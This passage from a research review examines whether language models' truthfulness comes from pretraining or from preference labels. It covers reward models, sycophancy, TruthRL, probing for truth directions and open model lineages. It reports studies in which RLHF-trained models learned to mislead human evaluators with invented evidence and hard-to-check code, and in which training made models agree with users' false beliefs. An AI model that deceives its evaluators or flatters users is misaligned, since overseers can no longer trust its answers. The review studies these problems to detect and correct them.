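A trained language model therefore implies a reward of its own, which is high for answers that have become more likely. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and *Z*(*x*) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Writing π for the model in training and π₀ for the starting model, the penalty for each pair becomes

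−log σ(β log[π(*y*_w)/π₀(*y*_w)] − β log[π(*y*_l)/π₀(*y*_l)])

In the Great Wall example, the false answer's log-probability rises by 0.73 and the true answer's falls by 1.27. The difference is 2, and multiplying by β gives 1, which corresponds to the labellers' 73%. With enough data and a flexible enough model, DPO therefore ends at the same 0.17 as reinforcement learning, and both methods train the model towards whichever answer the labellers favoured.

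### The case that labels carry truth

Labellers favour truthful answers to some extent, but truth is one weak influence among many on their choices. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a set of preference labels collected by the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and then predicted the labellers' choices from these features. The predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as those of a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same labels. Other things being equal, labellers were more likely to prefer truthful answers, and also answers that matched the user's beliefs. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

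A weak influence may be enough if the reward model generalizes from it. The reward model starts as a copy of a language model, so it inherits any truth direction that pretraining produced. Its extra layer takes a weighted sum of activations, as a probe does. Labels on questions that people can check could therefore train this layer to weight that direction, and the reward model would then favour true answers to questions nobody checked. This is Christiano's argument about simple truth directions, applied to the reward model.

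An experiment by Sharma and colleagues suggests that reward models have a truth signal but use only part of it. The researchers had the reward model behind Claude 2 pick the best of several answers. They then added a dialogue before each prompt in which the user explicitly asked for truthful answers, and the reward model picked more truthful answers than before. Its weights hadn't changed, so it could tell true answers from false ones better than its ordinary scores showed.

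### Rewarding truth directly

Developers can also replace the labeller's opinion with reference answers. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. A judging model, Llama 3.3 70B, classifies each response by comparing it with the reference answer.

The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to the same question and favours those that score above the group's average. Suppose one answer is wrong and another is "I don't know". A reward with two values, +1 for correct and −1 for anything else, scores them equally, so the model learns nothing from the comparison. A reward with three values scores "I don't know" above the wrong answer. If the group also contains a correct answer, "I don't know" can fall below the average, which discourages the model from saying it when it can answer the question.

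The values also determine when a guess is better than "I don't know". A guess that is right with probability *p* earns 2*p* − 1 on average. With three values, "I don't know" earns 0, so the model should answer only when *p* is above one half. With two values, "I don't know" earns −1, so any guess with some chance of being right is better on average.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested it on other questions from the same set, with web pages supplied for each question. Their truthfulness score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

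| Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Truthfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| SFT on reference answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 1.4 |
| RLHF | 52.7% | 39.7% | 7.6% | 13.1 |
| Two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| Three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

The three-valued reward more than halved the share of wrong answers. It also helped on three question sets not used in training. On a subset of CRAG that almost no method answered correctly, the model answered "I don't know" 84.5% of the time and was wrong on the rest.

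The results without web pages show more clearly what the reward taught. Correct answers fell slightly, from 40.1% to 38.7%, while wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 16.3%. The model had learned to guess less often, not to recall more facts, and that requires some internal indication of which answers are likely to be wrong. Some of that indication existed before the reward training. When the team sampled many answers from the model without that training and took the most common one, it made fewer errors and answered "I don't know" more often.

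TruthRL shows that a reward can reflect whether an answer is true when someone already has the correct answers. The quality of the checking matters a lot. When a simple rule-based check replaced the judging model, the trained model said "I don't know" to nearly everything and gave almost no correct answers. For questions without a reference answer, developers still have people or other models judge which answer looks better.

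### Errors that labellers miss

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards: one for being correct, a human evaluator's rating, and the automatic score that stands in for the evaluator during training. Training raises the automatic score. If that score shares the evaluators' weaknesses, their ratings can rise too, even when the answers aren't correct any more often.

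The team tested this with 7-billion-parameter models on programming problems and on questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. For the questions, they trained one model with a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. They trained another with a reward model fitted to human judgements of answers and supporting arguments for this task. For the programming problems, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Evaluators then judged answers from before and after RLHF, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

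| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' errors, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% after. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and they wrote programs that were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

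The evaluators had little time, and might catch more errors with more time or better tools. For the programming result, the researchers used a reward they designed to resemble human checking, not preference labels. Still, the experiment shows how ordinary training can lead to evaluators approving incorrect answers, even when no one is trying to produce a misleading model. It leaves open whether the models represented their wrong answers as false. A probe that had almost perfectly detected deliberate flaws in another model's programs did no better than chance on these errors.

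Labellers may also judge truth by how an answer sounds. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) hypothesizes that people are more likely to believe a confident statement, and that complex language makes its writer seem knowledgeable. If so, asking labellers to rate accuracy separately from overall quality wouldn't remove the problem, because style would affect the accuracy ratings too.

### What the reward model brings from pretraining

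Even perfect labels cover only a small part of what a model might be asked. On other questions, the reward depends on how the reward model generalizes, which depends partly on the language model it was built from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. When the two models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma scored forms of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

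The team repeated the comparison by training its own reward models, built on Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed over the first few thousand steps, but it remained after training on about 77,000 preference pairs. It took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to bring them close together, and even then both still differed from a reward model built on Qwen. The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma already showed the same difference in preferred words, before any assistant training.

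These results show that a large set of labels can leave part of the reward undetermined, and that the starting model then determines that part. They don't show that reward models inherit factual beliefs, because no answer to "the greatest thing ever" is true or false. For factual claims, the starting model's influence could help if the reward model inherited a good signal for careful sources, or hurt if it inherited a myth that dominated the pretraining text. Either way, the reward would contain judgements that no labeller made, so not all of it would come from human feedback.

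### When labels make a model agree more

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. They begin by taking the reward as given. For a prompt that expresses a false belief, let *p* be the starting model's probability of agreeing. Let *M*₁ be the average of exp(*r*/β) over its agreeing answers, and *M*₀ the same average over its correcting answers. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of Rafailov and colleagues' β, which appears here.) At the exact solution,

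change in the probability of agreeing = *p*(1 − *p*)(*M*₁ − *M*₀)/*Z*

In the Great Wall example, this is 0.4 × 0.6 × (7.39 − 1)/3.56, or 0.43, which raises the probability of the false answer from 0.40 to 0.83. Agreement grows exactly when *M*₁ is larger than *M*₀. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero when the starting model nearly always gives the same kind of answer, so those answers change little.

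When training is gentle, meaning that β is large, exp(*r*/β) is close to 1 + *r*/β. Agreement then grows if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than corrections. This leads back to the labels, because under the Bradley-Terry model the difference between two rewards equals the log-odds of the labellers' choice. The average gap in reward is therefore

*B* = average of log[*P*/(1 − *P*)]

over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer, where *P* is the probability that a labeller prefers the agreeing one. If *B* is positive, gentle training increases agreement with the false belief. If it is negative, gentle training reduces it. Where the Bradley-Terry model fits the labels only approximately, *B* has to exceed a margin that grows with the error before the result is guaranteed.

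*B* can be negative even when labellers prefer agreement most of the time. Suppose that all corrections are equally good, that nine in ten agreeing answers beat them 60% of the time, and that the other tenth are so crude that they win only 1% of the time. Labellers then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but *B* is 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60), or about −0.09. Gentle training would reduce agreement, mainly by removing the crude answers. Stronger training would increase it. With β = 0.5, *M*₁ is about 2.0, because the better agreeing answers dominate the average, while *M*₀ is 1. The direction of the change therefore depends on how hard developers optimize and which answers the starting model tends to write, as well as on the labels.

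### How much real labels favour agreement

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured the preference for agreement in three sets of human labels. They had a language model grade how strongly each answer endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim was valid. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons in which the chosen answer endorsed the claim more strongly than the rejected one, minus the percentage in which it endorsed the claim less strongly.

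| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of labellers' preference for agreement comes from cases where the user is right and agreeing is truthful. This weakens the common explanation that labellers simply like flattery. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that such labels may still teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward. If most users in the data are right, "agree with the user" and "say what is true" predict nearly the same choices, so the labels can't determine which one the reward model learns.

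The datasets differ most when the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labels are more biased when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may believe the mistaken claim. Chatbot Arena's users judge answers to their own prompts, and its labels show by far the strongest preference for endorsing invalid moral claims. That fits the conjecture, although the three datasets also differ in their labellers, their instructions and the models that wrote the answers.

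Replacing human labellers with models doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on scores from a judging model whose instructions emphasized values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The trained model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than when the judge's instructions played those values down. The team had selected values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random sometimes raised agreement and sometimes lowered it.

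### Evidence from reward models and a proposed correction

Shapira and colleagues tested for the bias in three open reward models with between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used prompts in which the user adds a mistaken guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" to a question. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that put accuracy first. The supportive answers earned the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, and the accuracy-first answers did on the rest.

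They then had a reward model pick the best of *N* answers from a fine-tuned model. As *N* grew, the picked answers agreed with the user more often where the measured gap favoured agreement, and less often where it favoured correction. This supports the link between reward and behaviour, but the size of the gap is less certain. The agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions, and the team didn't control for length or tone, so a reward model that gives higher scores to an encouraging style would seem to reward agreement. Some questions, such as one about the model's favourite colour, don't have a factual answer.

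The proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from growing is

λ = max(0, β log(*M*₁/*M*₀))

In the Great Wall example, λ is 0.5 × log 7.39, or 1, which cancels the false answer's advantage and returns the model to 0.6 and 0.4. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that agree no more than the starting model does, this one is closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. They suggest using a single average penalty in practice, since calculating one for every prompt would take too much computation. They didn't train a model with it, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score from the reward when picking the best of several answers.

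The correction prevents training from making the model more sycophantic, but it doesn't make the model more truthful than it was at the start. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when an answer only implies it. The penalty applies only to prompts that express a false belief, so developers have to know which beliefs are false before they can use it.

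## Choosing models and comparisons that can separate the two sources

A finished assistant carries the effects of both pretraining and preference labels. To separate them, a researcher can ask the same questions at each stage of one model's training, from the base model through supervised fine-tuning and preference training to the released assistant, and see where the answers change. Comparing two different assistants helps little, because they usually differ in their pretraining text, their example answers and their labels.

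Researchers have to measure the model's internal representations as well as its outputs. For the myth about the Great Wall, they could record a probe score at the same layer of every checkpoint, the probabilities of "True" and "False", and the answer after a user insists that the Wall is visible. A single truthfulness score per stage would combine these measurements, so it could rise after SFT and fall after preference training even if the model's internal representation of truth had not changed.

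### Which lineages are open enough

This design needs a checkpoint from every stage and the data that went into it. Five families come close.

| Lineage | Parameters | What the developers publish | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | The pretraining text and checkpoints from throughout pretraining | No SFT or preference-trained versions |
| OLMo 2 | 1 to 32 billion | Training data, code, logs and thousands of checkpoints | Instruction data in midtraining |
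| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | Data and checkpoints for every stage | Instruction data and model-written reasoning in midtraining |
| Tülu 3 | 8, 70 and 405 billion | Post-training data, with SFT, DPO and final checkpoints | Nobody outside Meta has the pretraining text of its base model, Llama 3.1 |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | Data and checkpoints for every stage | One small size |

Pythia is the best model family for studying how a signal develops during pretraining. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* that all its sizes trained on the same text in the same order. A difference between a small and a large Pythia therefore can't come from the data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a similarly open release that also includes assistant models.

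*Tulu 3* (2024) describes in detail the example answers and preference labels used to train the Tülu 3 models. But these models were built on Llama 3.1, and researchers can't look up what text Llama 3.1 learned from or whether that text included the test questions.

The Olmo 3 data are public at every stage, but the stages don't form a single sequence. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without reasoning first, from the SFT checkpoint of the reasoning version, so it had already been trained on about 2.27 million reasoning examples before its own 2.15 million. Comparing the base model directly with the Instruct SFT checkpoint therefore measures the effects of both sets, not just the second. A separate branch, RL-Zero, goes directly from the base model to reinforcement learning. Its mathematics and code versions skip the SFT answers and the preference pairs, so they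 can show what a model does without either.

All five families are well behind the strongest current models, whose developers publish neither their base models nor their data.

### What each explanation predicts

| Test | If pretraining supplies the judgement | If feedback supplies it | Results that fit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes on base models | Probes separate true from false on new topics, before any instruction data | Until post-training, probes find only word associations | A high score on a base model whose midtraining included instructions |
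| Early checkpoints | The signal grows during pretraining, as the model learns facts | The signal stays weak until post-training | A rise during midtraining |
| Transfer between stages | A probe trained on the base model works on the assistant, and the reverse | A probe trained on the assistant fails on the base model, and so does a new one | Transfer fails, but a new probe works at each stage |
| Elicitation without labels | It works on the base model, about as well as training on labels | It works only on the assistant | Success on an assistant, or on a base model that has seen the test questions |
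| One base model, different labels | The internal signal survives labels that reward falsehoods, even if the answers change | The internal signal follows the labels | No difference between sets of labels that agree about what is true |

These predictions concern what the model judges to be true, because its answers could improve through a change only in what it reports. For example, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model scored 46.8 on TruthfulQA after SFT and 56.1 after DPO. A change in the model's judgement could explain that increase, but so could a change only in what it reports.

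The Tülu 3 team also tried different labels. It had five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, judge the same answers to 10,000 prompts, and trained a model on each set of judgements. The five trained models scored between 55.4 and 56.1 on TruthfulQA. The judges probably agreed about most facts, in which case both explanations predict the same result, so the similar scores don't show that labels matter little. The comparison would be informative if the labels differed on what is true.

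A researcher can also keep the post-training data fixed and change the base model. The Tülu 3 team trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the same SFT data, and the models scored 31.5 and 49.4 respectively on a set of competition mathematics problems. The base model therefore determined much of that ability. Repeating the comparison with a measure of how well models tell true statements from false ones would test whether that ability also comes from the base model.

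None of these tests works if the measurement is already at its maximum. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes to tell morally loaded sentences from neutral ones at 37 early checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B. Average accuracy reached about 95% by step 4,000, after roughly 8 billion tokens, and hardly changed through the last checkpoint at step 36,000. A probe on such an easy task would give the same score before and after SFT, whatever SFT had done. Reblitz-Richardson proposes adding random noise to the activations and recording how much it takes to bring the probe's accuracy below 60%. It is safest to compare these noise levels within a single layer, because later layers have larger activations and the same amount of noise disturbs them less.

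### Base models that have already seen assistant text

Olmo 3's midtraining data has 100 billion tokens, of which 6.1 billion are instructions with answers from the Tülu 3 fine-tuning set and an older collection called Flan. Another 13.9 billion are questions and answers that models wrote from web text, and 8.3 billion are models' worked reasoning. Choosing OLMo 2 instead doesn't avoid the problem, since its midtraining data also included Flan.

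Midtraining is short but can change a model a lot. It raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's average math score from 23.5 to 59.8. If midtraining strengthened a truth signal by a similar amount, a researcher who looked only at the finished base model would mistakenly attribute an effect of the instruction data to ordinary web text.

Assistant text also influenced the main pretraining stage, though less directly. Ettinger and colleagues ranked web pages with a classifier whose examples of good text included two collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat. They dropped low-scoring pages and repeated some of the highest-scoring ones up to seven times. The pages date from as late as December 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, so some must contain chatbot output.

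The simplest remedy is to use the checkpoint from the end of pretraining and treat midtraining as a separate stage. The Olmo 3 team kept chat and question-answer data out of pretraining and released the checkpoints. Pythia provides a further check because its training text, the Pile, dates from 2020. A signal that appears in both Pythia and the Olmo 3 checkpoint is unlikely to depend on chatbot text.

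The training data may also contain the test questions. Flan contained complete test or validation sets of some benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues removed the overlaps they found, but they searched for the benchmarks in their own evaluation suite, and TruthfulQA is not among those they report. Preference data can also contain test questions. UltraFeedback, a popular source of preference pairs, included TruthfulQA questions until the Tülu 3 team removed them. Preference training on those questions could raise a model's TruthfulQA score without making the model more truthful in general.

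When training data is closed, researchers have to rely on indirect evidence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes models whose benchmark scores improved even when developers rewarded their answers at random, which should happen only with certain kinds of contamination. It also describes a partial remedy in which researchers change the questions slightly and check whether the score drops.

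*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) can't search Llama's pretraining text either. It tries to reassure readers by noting that Llama's base models score close to chance when asked directly, with about 60% on TruthfulQA. This is weak evidence, because the method depends on knowledge in base models that their direct answers don't show. The paper's other points are stronger. It rewrote the TruthfulQA questions as a classification task, and it notes that random rewards improve Qwen's scores but not Llama's.

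### Feedback that arrives as example answers

A change between the base model and the SFT model doesn't rule out human feedback as the cause, because other assistants wrote many of the example answers. Only 16,632 examples in the Tülu 3 fine-tuning set, or 1.8%, come from the two conversation collections that volunteers and hired experts created. Another 100,000 are conversations with GPT-4. The team had GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the answers for 284,919 more, or about 30%. Olmo 3's SFT answers come largely from QwQ-32B, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.1.

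Developers had already used feedback to shape how these assistants answer. If preference labels taught GPT-4o to correct false assumptions, or to go along with them, any model trained to imitate its answers can pick up the same habit. In a stage-by-stage comparison, the habit would then appear to come from SFT. *Don't Blame The Preferences* found that deference to users is mostly in place before preference training, but acknowledges that it can't trace this influence.

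To separate the two sources, a researcher could fine-tune one base model twice on the same prompts, once with answers that people wrote and once with an AI assistant's answers. The two sets of answers should match in length and accuracy, because a difference in either could explain the result.

In the preference stage, as with the Olmo 3 pairs, the judgements may not come from people. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, and the answer with the highest average became the preferred one. Suppose a thorough but false answer gets 5, 5, 3 and 2, and a short true one gets 2, 2, 5 and 5. The averages are 3.75 and 3.5, so the false answer becomes the preferred one. The labels include GPT-4o's explicit judgement of truth, but the other ratings can outweigh it. To test what people's labels teach, a researcher needs data in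 which people made the choices, such as HH-RLHF.

### Prompt formats and question sets

Assistants are trained with a chat template, a fixed layout with special markers for the user's and the assistant's turns. Base models usually do better with plain text. Testing both with the template can therefore make SFT look like the source of an ability that the base model already had but couldn't show in that format.

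Ettinger and colleagues found a large effect of this kind when they compared versions of their midtraining data. A model trained on instructions in plain text scored 49.43 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The score was 0 when the training data used a chat template with special markers, and 46.02 when the same template was written in ordinary characters. The model that scored 0 had not lost its ability to do arithmetic, but it had learned to produce the special markers in its answers, which mostly disrupted the program that extracted the answers for scoring.

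*Don't Blame The Preferences* gives base models a plain question-and-answer prompt in its test of social advice and also reports their scores with incoherent answers left out. The plain prompt is fairer than forcing a template on them, but the format then changes along with the training stage. Leaving out incoherent answers may also remove the harder questions for the base models only. A better design runs every checkpoint in both formats, compares the probabilities of fixed answers instead of extracting answers from free text, and reports scores on the questions that every checkpoint answered coherently.

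Choosing questions by one model's accuracy creates a different bias. Suppose a base model and its assistant both always answer the same 600 of 1,000 true-or-false questions correctly and answer the other 400 at random, independently of each other. Each gets about 800 right. If a researcher keeps only the 800 that the assistant got right, the assistant scores 100% on them. The base model gets the same 600 right and about half of the other 200, for a total of about 700, or 87.5%. The selection alone creates this 12.5-point gap.

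Tests of whether a model abandons a correct answer also have a version of this problem, because they can only use questions that the model first answers correctly. Researchers can use a model from another lineage to choose the questions, or compare checkpoints only on questions that all of them answer correctly. Rephrasing each question and asking it again helps to remove lucky guesses.

### Claims that need a new training run

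Following a lineage shows when a change appeared, but not which part of the training caused it. Between a base model and its SFT version, the topics, format, answer style and training settings all change together. A causal claim requires at least two training runs that differ in only one respect.

Such runs cost less than you might expect. Ettinger and colleagues price an H100 chip at $2 an hour, and report that each chip processed 7,700 tokens a second when they trained their 7-billion-parameter model. The table applies these figures to a single run, using the numbers of chips and hours that the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 teams report for SFT and DPO. It excludes the cost of preparing data.

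| Claim | What to change | What to hold fixed | Computing cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference labels create the judgement | Swap the preferred and rejected answers where only one is true | Starting checkpoint, prompts, answers, order, number of steps | At most about $2,300 for 32 billion parameters |
| SFT answers pass on earlier feedback | Who wrote the answers | Base model, prompts, length and accuracy of answers | About $400 for 8 billion parameters and a set the size of Tülu 3's |
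| Instruction data in midtraining create the judgement | Replace the instructions with web text | Pretraining checkpoint, number of tokens, settings | About $7,200 for 7 billion parameters |
| True statements appearing together create the judgement | How true and false statements are grouped into documents | The statements themselves and how often each appears | About $5,500 for 7 billion parameters and 76 billion tokens |

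Swapping labels isolates their effect especially well because both runs use the same text. If the answers become less truthful but probes still separate true from false on topics that the labels never covered, the labels changed what the model reports but not its judgement. However, the paired answers need similar lengths. If the preferred answers are usually longer, swapping the labels also teaches the model to prefer short answers. Before filtering, the preferred answer was at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the Olmo 3 Instruct pairs that came from a large and a small model. The Olmo team limited the difference to 100 tokens in its chat data.

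Each version needs several runs with different random seeds. Three SFT runs of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model differed only in their seed, and their average scores ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. A two-point difference between single runs of two versions could therefore come from the seed alone.

The Olmo 3 team has done a version of the midtraining experiment. It trained two models on 100 billion tokens each, one with the instructions and worked reasoning and one without. The first averaged 50.7 on the team's base-model benchmarks, and the second averaged 48.8. Nobody has reported probing either model for truth.

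Reblitz-Richardson ran a smaller experiment of this kind, fine-tuning on moral stories, on plain moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on text without moral content. The best probe accuracy was about 75% in all three cases. But the noise needed to make the probes fail averaged 5.63 after the plain statements, compared with 6.94 and 7.38 after the other two kinds of text. The content of the training text changed how robust the representation was, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

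Changing the pretraining text is the hardest of these experiments. A full run on 5.93 trillion tokens would cost about $430,000 for a 7-billion-parameter model. A much shorter run could be enough, since most of the truth signal in Pythia 6.9B appeared in the first seventh of its training. The larger obstacle is that nobody has labelled the statements in a web-sized corpus as true or false. A researcher could instead add invented facts, with known true and false versions, to otherwise ordinary text, and vary only whether the false ones appear together in the same document.

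## Finding a truth signal inside a model and ruling out false finds

A probe can score highly by tracking something other than truth, as Laubrock's first probe did with cities and countries. So a high score needs checking before it counts as evidence about where a model's sense of truth came from.

### Building a probe

Much of the current work on truth directions builds on *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). Earlier probes had failed on statements containing the word "not", so they had probably found something that only correlates with truth. Marks and Tegmark started with statements about facts so simple that the models had almost certainly learned them. They filled in templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'" and "*x* is larger than *y*", and made matching sets with "not" inserted. They tested Llama 2 models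 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, all without chat training, so post-training can't explain what they found.

The next choice is which token and layer to read. Marks and Tegmark gave the model two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and recorded how strongly it favoured "TRUE" over "FALSE". They ran it again with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true. Then they copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one token and layer at a time. If copying the activations for a single token and layer pushes the model towards "TRUE", the answer depends on something stored there.

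Activations at three places in the prompt mattered. Those at the city's name probably encode which city it is, and those at the end of the prompt encode the answer the model is about to give. The statement's last word and full stop, which fall between these two places, carried information about the statement as a whole. Marks and Tegmark read the activations at the full stop, using layer 15 for the 13-billion-parameter model. When they read the last word instead, statements ending in "China" sometimes clustered together whether or not they were true. They also removed the labelled examples before probing, so nothing in the prompt asked the model to judge the statement. This partly answers Christiano's worry that a probe may find only the answer a model is about to give.

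The last choice is how to compute the direction. The difference of means and logistic regression can give quite different results, as an example with two activations shows. Suppose that being true adds (1, 0) to a statement's activations and being false subtracts it. An unrelated property, say formality, adds *f* × (1, 1), where *f* is equally likely to be any whole number from −3 to 3, whether the statement is true or false.

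Formality averages out, so the difference of means is (2, 0), which is exactly the truth direction. It classifies badly, though, because formality also changes the first number. A very formal false statement has a first number of −1 + 3 = 2, while a very informal true one has 1 − 3 = −2. Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), which separates the two groups perfectly because subtracting the second number from the first cancels formality. But adding (1, −1) to a false statement's activations turns them into those of a true statement and also lowers formality by 1. Marks and Tegmark therefore preferred the difference of means for finding the direction a model uses, and corrected for other features only when they tested a probe on the kind of statement it was trained on.

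### Transfer and steering

If a direction represents truth, it should work on statements unlike those used to find it. In the two larger models, probes that Marks and Tegmark trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations. Training on opposite statements helped, because a probe trained on both plain and negated statements about cities can't rely on how closely the city and country are associated.

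The team also checked whether the probes had found truth or just probable text. The two often differ for negated statements. For example, the largest model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. The team trained separate probes on non-factual text that ended in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely. These probes could tell true statements from false ones in a set of Spanish translations, where truth and probability nearly coincide, but they did worse than chance on some sets where truth and probability conflict. The models therefore represent something about truth beyond how likely a sentence is.

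Transfer doesn't show that the model uses the direction, so Marks and Tegmark also steered it. They added the direction to the activations of false Spanish translations, or subtracted it from true ones, and recorded the effect on *D*, the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). For false statements, the effect is

(*D* after steering − *D* for false statements) / (*D* for true statements − *D* for false statements)

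If *D* is −0.6 for false statements and 0.4 for true ones, the gap is 1.0. Steering that raises *D* for false statements to 0.2 closes 0.8 of that gap, so the effect is 0.8. An effect of 1 means the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. The table gives the effects of making false statements seem true and of making true statements seem false.

| Statements used to find the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
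|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The two methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but the difference of means had a far larger effect in the 13-billion-parameter model. In the last row, a direction for likely text produced 70% of the full effect in one condition, even though it is a poor guide to truth in general. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because true translations are also probable, but they list it among the results they couldn't explain. Steering can show that a model's answers depend on a direction, but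 it may not show what the direction represents. These statements are also too uncontroversial to separate what is true from what people commonly believe.

### Searching for truth without labels

Labels limit a probe to questions that somebody can answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which replaces labels with the logical fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The method has five steps.

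1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". One version of each pair is true, but nothing in the data marks which.
2. Run both through the model and record the activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". Without this normalization, the clearest difference within every pair would be the final word.
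4. Fit a probe that turns activations into a probability of being true. Call it *p*⁺ for the "Yes" version and *p*⁻ for the "No" version. Training minimizes the average over all pairs of (*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².
5. Average *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, and answer "Yes" if the result is above one half.

The first term in step 4 is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 meets this condition. The second term, the confidence loss, penalizes such a probe because it is small only when one of the two probabilities is close to zero. With *p*⁺ = 0.9 and *p*⁻ = 0.2, the consistency loss is 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.04, for a total of 0.05. Always outputting 0.5 gives a total loss of 0.25. Always outputting 0 gives a confidence loss of 0 but a consistency loss of 1.

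Swapping the two probabilities leaves the total unchanged, so a probe that gets everything wrong does as well as one that gets everything right. The method sorts statements into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues reported the better of the two accuracies, which takes one bit of information from the labels. They also proposed a way to identify the false group without labels. If two statements fall in different groups, joining them with "and" must give a false statement, so the group it falls in is the false one.

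Across ten datasets and five models, the method's average accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% when the models were asked directly. The direct questions were "zero-shot", meaning the prompt contained no examples, and the threshold was set so that each answer came up half the time. The averages leave out a sixth model, T0, whose training had included nine of the ten datasets.

| Model | Training on labelled tasks before the test | Asked directly | Contrast-consistent search | Logistic regression with labels |
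|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | None | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | Some, mixed into pretraining | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| RoBERTa | Whether one sentence follows from another | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | Whether one sentence follows from another | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| UnifiedQA | Question answering, including one of the ten datasets | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
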